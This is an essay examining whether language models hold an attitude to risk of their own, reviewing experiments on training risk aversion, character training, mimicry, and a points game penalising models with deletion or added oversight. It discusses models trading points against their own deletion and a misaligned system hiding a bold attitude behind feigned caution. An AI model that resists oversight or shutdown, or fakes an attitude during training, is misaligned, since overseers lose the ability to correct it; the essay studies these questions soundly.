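|---|---|---|
| No training | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns to imitate worked answers | 70% |
| Tie training | The same, but in some questions the best options are exactly tied | 70% |
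| Direct preference optimisation | The model learns from pairs of answers to favour the cautious one | 52% |
| Activation steering | Researchers adjust the model's internal signals while it answers | 39% |

The effects also appeared in a smaller and a larger Qwen model and in models from Google and Meta. A workshop summary of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives slightly different rates for the three kinds of training (65%, 67% and 46%). It also reports that steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama. In a separate test, a model trained to score answers rated risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned caution carries over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, but not consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe.

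The model had never seen such sums, so it must have learned something general. But even after the best training, it passed up the safe option in about three questions out of ten, so we would hesitate to say it has a strategy of avoiding risk.

The model may have learned only what the right answers look like, without acquiring an attitude to risk. Or it may have acquired a different attitude from the one its trainers had in mind. For example, a system that values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p² takes $40 over a 50% chance of $100, because it values the gamble at 0.25 × 100 = $25. Offered a 50% chance of everything in the universe, it still divides the value of the prize by four, but the prize is so large that it takes the gamble. This system would be purely and consistently risk-averse, yet the benchmark would count it as a failure. Even training data that rule out this system can't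 rule out a utility function that matches the target up to $100 and then rises in a straight line.

The model may also have the intended attitude but apply it badly. The scoring result gives this some support, because a model can recognise cautious reasoning almost perfectly. But recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, and a person can know what prudence requires without being prudent.

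### When the questions stop looking like the training

Changing the format helps to distinguish a habit from an attitude. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on gambles with models trained on a written character. They wrote twelve versions of a short first-person "constitution", with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt then taught a copy without it. The student trained on 960 open-ended situations in areas such as personal finance and charity, and never saw a menu of options with numerical probabilities.

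The researchers then changed the form of the test by replacing percentages with words such as "likely", placing the decision inside a longer task, making the model act through a software tool, or letting it divide a budget freely. On two Qwen models, the best character-trained students made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of these cases on average, against 46–57% for models trained on gambles. On two Gemma models, the gamble-trained versions did as well as the students or better. The students' figures are also on the high side, because they come from the best of twelve constitutions.

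The most informative failure was on the budget task, where models trained on gambles often answered in the format they had learned and put the entire budget on the gamble. The same models had looked cautious when choosing from a menu, so whatever they had learned was tied to how the question was presented. The larger Gemma student instead answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question designed to check how much risk it would accept. It seems to have learned to be cautious without learning how much caution was appropriate.

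Persistence isn't always desirable. Zhang and colleagues found that caution about the model's own money partly carried over to computing time, a user's money and lives saved. Only the caution about the system's own resources is useful for the safety proposal. A rescue program that applied the same curve to lives would soon place little or no value on saving more people. A person with a settled character may have good reasons to be careful with her savings and bold in a rescue. So the test should be whether the attitude changes when the subject matter gives no reason for it to change.

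Role-play makes it harder to tell whether a model has a risk strategy of its own. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) cites research showing that personality prompts and assigned roles systematically shift models' preferences. An actor who plays a gambler returns to their own attitude to risk after the performance, but it is less clear what attitude, if any, a model returns to when it stops playing a role.

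### Systems that are hard to deceive

The gambles in these experiments were imaginary, and the researchers asked the model to suppose that it had a bank account and could spend the money as it liked. A more capable system might realise that nothing was at stake and learn only how to answer questions about imaginary money. Zhang's team therefore assumes that developers may have to train future systems with real payments. Developers can afford this only when the sums are small, so the team limited training to $100.

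In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley says he isn't confident that a badly misaligned system would remain cautious in very different situations, and that it is hard to be confident of this kind of carry-over for any safety property. He thinks the chances are good enough to justify larger experiments. One critic worries that the caution might spread too far, making a secretly misaligned system too wary to do anything unusual, including accepting a deal that would benefit both sides.

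If a system only pretends to have become cautious, its developers have failed to change its attitude to risk. The system still has the bold attitude it has been hiding, which has survived an attempt to train it away. That attitude has a better claim to be the system's own than the caution of a model that memorized its answers.

### Copying people

Language models learn from human writing, so an apparent attitude to risk could simply repeat what people say. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. They offered each model a choice between a safe amount in one currency and a gamble with an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. The models took the safe amount more often when it was in Tenits, though this preference weakened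 as the safe amount shrank.

In another version, the models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which shows only that people like more money. The models still favoured Tenits. An experimenter who tested them only with safe payments in Tenits would have thought them more risk-averse than an experimenter who used only safe payments in Tanas.

Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models research reviews that put people's average loss aversion at 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07, where 1 means that losses and gains matter equally. The models' own choices were more loss-averse when the review reported stronger loss aversion, even though the text called it a bias. The prompt weakens this as evidence of copying, because it told the models to use only the information provided, and a person given that instruction might also answer as the review suggests. The currency experiment gave no such instruction,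 so the models' failure there is clearer. Both models are old, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) looked for preferences that a model could less easily have copied from people. They asked eight models to play a game in which choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points, and told them the goal was to earn as many as possible. In five categories, choosing 3 also brought a penalty for the model, such as reduced computing capacity, more human oversight or deletion, with its severity set on a scale from 0 to 10. In a sixth category, choosing 2 brought free time. The researchers repeated each question 50 times at every level.

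A model that cared about the drawback of taking the third point should give up the point once the drawback was severe enough, and keep giving it up as the drawback got worse. Of the 48 combinations of model and category, only five showed this pattern clearly, while 17 showed a weak trade-off and 26 showed none. The researchers also told the models that it was the final round, to test whether they had only been protecting their ability to earn points later. The results didn't fit that explanation either.

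Mikaelson and colleagues take this as evidence that current models lack unified preferences. The 26 combinations with no trade-off are weaker evidence than they seem, because they include models that chose 3 every time. Such a model might value points more than computing capacity, or it might be following its instructions. The five successes are also open to doubt, because three involved deletion, the one threat on the list that appears constantly in human stories about machines.

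These choices don't reveal an attitude to risk either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up the third point only when the chance of deletion reached 50%. If it was maximising expected points, it valued its own existence at between 2 and 2.5 points. It may instead have valued its existence more and been willing to gamble with it, or never have believed the threat, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

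### Keeping an attitude for reasons

A machine's attitude to risk could be distinct, stable and original and still be only a reflex. In the strongest sense, the attitude belongs to the machine only if the machine can defend it, give it up when the reasons against it are good enough, and keep it when they aren't. Savage passed this test when he noticed that his choices in Allais's lottery conflicted with his principles and reversed one of the choices. He would have passed even if his reason for reversing it was bad.

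A fair test of a rescue program that sends the team to Accident 1 would be whether it reconsiders when given a good reason, such as that its answer will settle a hundred independent cases, and ignores an irrelevant remark, such as that today is Tuesday. By this standard, GPT-5.6 Sol does well at ignoring irrelevant remarks, but it also ignored whether the tokens were for itself or for a human whose preferences it had to estimate. Claude Opus 5 responds to more of the context, but it argued for opposite choices between the same two pension funds.

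A machine also lacks a risk strategy of its own if someone else sets its attitude to risk each time it is used. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a model that takes the desired level of risk aversion as an input, so an operator can make it bolder or more careful without retraining it. Such a model may be very useful, but it has no attitude to risk that it could defend as its own.

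Thornley and MacAskill claim that the exponential utility function they recommend seems reflectively stable, meaning that a system that had it would not want to change it on reflection. The usual argument is that an expected utility maximiser judges any replacement by its current utilities, and by that standard a version with different utilities will usually choose worse. The coordinator with r(p) = p² is less stable, because if she can foresee that she will want to switch to Accident 2 when no urgent call comes, she has a reason to wish that her later self weighed chances differently.

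However, a system can have this kind of stability without having good reasons for its attitude to risk. If it uses its current cautious function to score every proposal to change its caution, it will probably reject them all, including the sound ones, much as a fanatic rejects challenges to his views.

### Does it matter where the attitude came from?

Some people will object that none of these tests can show that an attitude to risk is the machine's own. They will say that the attitude came from a designer or a training process, so it belongs to whoever was responsible for that process, however stable or well defended it becomes.

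One reply is that people don't choose where their attitude to risk comes from either. They inherit temperaments and grow up in cautious or reckless families. *Evolutionarily optimal risk aversion* (Chmura, Nguyen and Biermann, 2026) links the risk aversion of people in an experiment to an underlying evolutionary parameter, and describes how people adjust their risk aversion when they learn what risks others took. If an attitude had to be free of outside causes to count as one's own, no human would have their own attitude to risk.

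This reply defeats the general form of the objection, but it doesn't show that any machine's attitude is its own. The objector can point out that developers, unlike evolution, choose a particular attitude for their own purposes and can change it later, as an operator adjusts a dial.

The first difference matters less than it seems. Parents often try to make their children careful, and when they succeed, we still regard the grown child's caution as her own. An attitude also doesn't become someone's own just because nobody intended it. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease can cause compulsive gambling as a side effect, and patients often feel that the urge isn't really theirs.

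The careful daughter's attitude to risk fits with the rest of her life in a way the patient's does not. She can examine her caution in light of other things she cares about, and relax it if it makes her give up too much. The patient's urge to gamble persists against his own judgement and goes away when a doctor changes the dose. The second difference between machines and people is therefore the serious one. As long as developers can overwrite a system's attitude whatever the system thinks, its hold on that attitude is weaker than a person's. But that weakness comes from the developers' power over the system, and a person whom someone could reprogram would be in the same position. It doesn't follow that the attitude was never the system's own.

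Whether a machine's attitude to risk is its own depends on what the machine can do with it. Having acquired the attitude through training doesn't rule this out. But the evidence so far shows that models acquire caution quickly and apply it unevenly, which is some way from holding it for reasons.

### Is maximising expected value a risk strategy?

A model that values a 50% chance of 20 tokens at 10 tokens might seem to have no attitude to risk. On this view, caution and boldness are attitudes that a chooser adds to the calculation of expected value, and a machine that simply maximises expected value adds neither.

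Weighing outcomes by their probabilities is a position on how to treat risk, just as giving next year's suffering the same weight as today's is a position on how to treat the future. Many defenders of expected utility theory would find this weighting natural, because they think it is just what taking probabilities seriously means, but they still need to defend it against rival rules. In Buchak's formula, it corresponds to r(p) = p, which is one risk function among many. A program that uses this function will take the gamble even in the 34% variant of the rescue, and someone who thinks that is right is taking a side on risk.

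The choices of a machine with no risk strategy would follow no rule, even with its values and probability estimates fixed. It might pick Accident 1 in the morning and Accident 2 in the afternoon, though nothing relevant had changed.

Maximising expected value is therefore a strategy, but that doesn't make it the machine's own. A conventional rescue program maximises expected value because an engineer chose the performance measure and the method, and the program can't consider an alternative. Language models are harder to judge. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models may be steadier because they use a simple calculation "rather than reflecting any deep stability of personality or risk attitudes". This overstates the contrast, since a person who always does the calculation and acts on it has a very stable attitude to risk. A better reason for doubt is that the models don't always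 choose by expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, grew more cautious about money as the stakes rose.

A model might calculate expected value because it has considered the alternatives and concluded that expected value is the right guide, or because the question looked like an arithmetic problem. One could test which by explaining why somebody might prefer the certain rescue and asking the model to choose again. A model that had considered the alternatives should be able to explain what is wrong with that reasoning, or change its answer.
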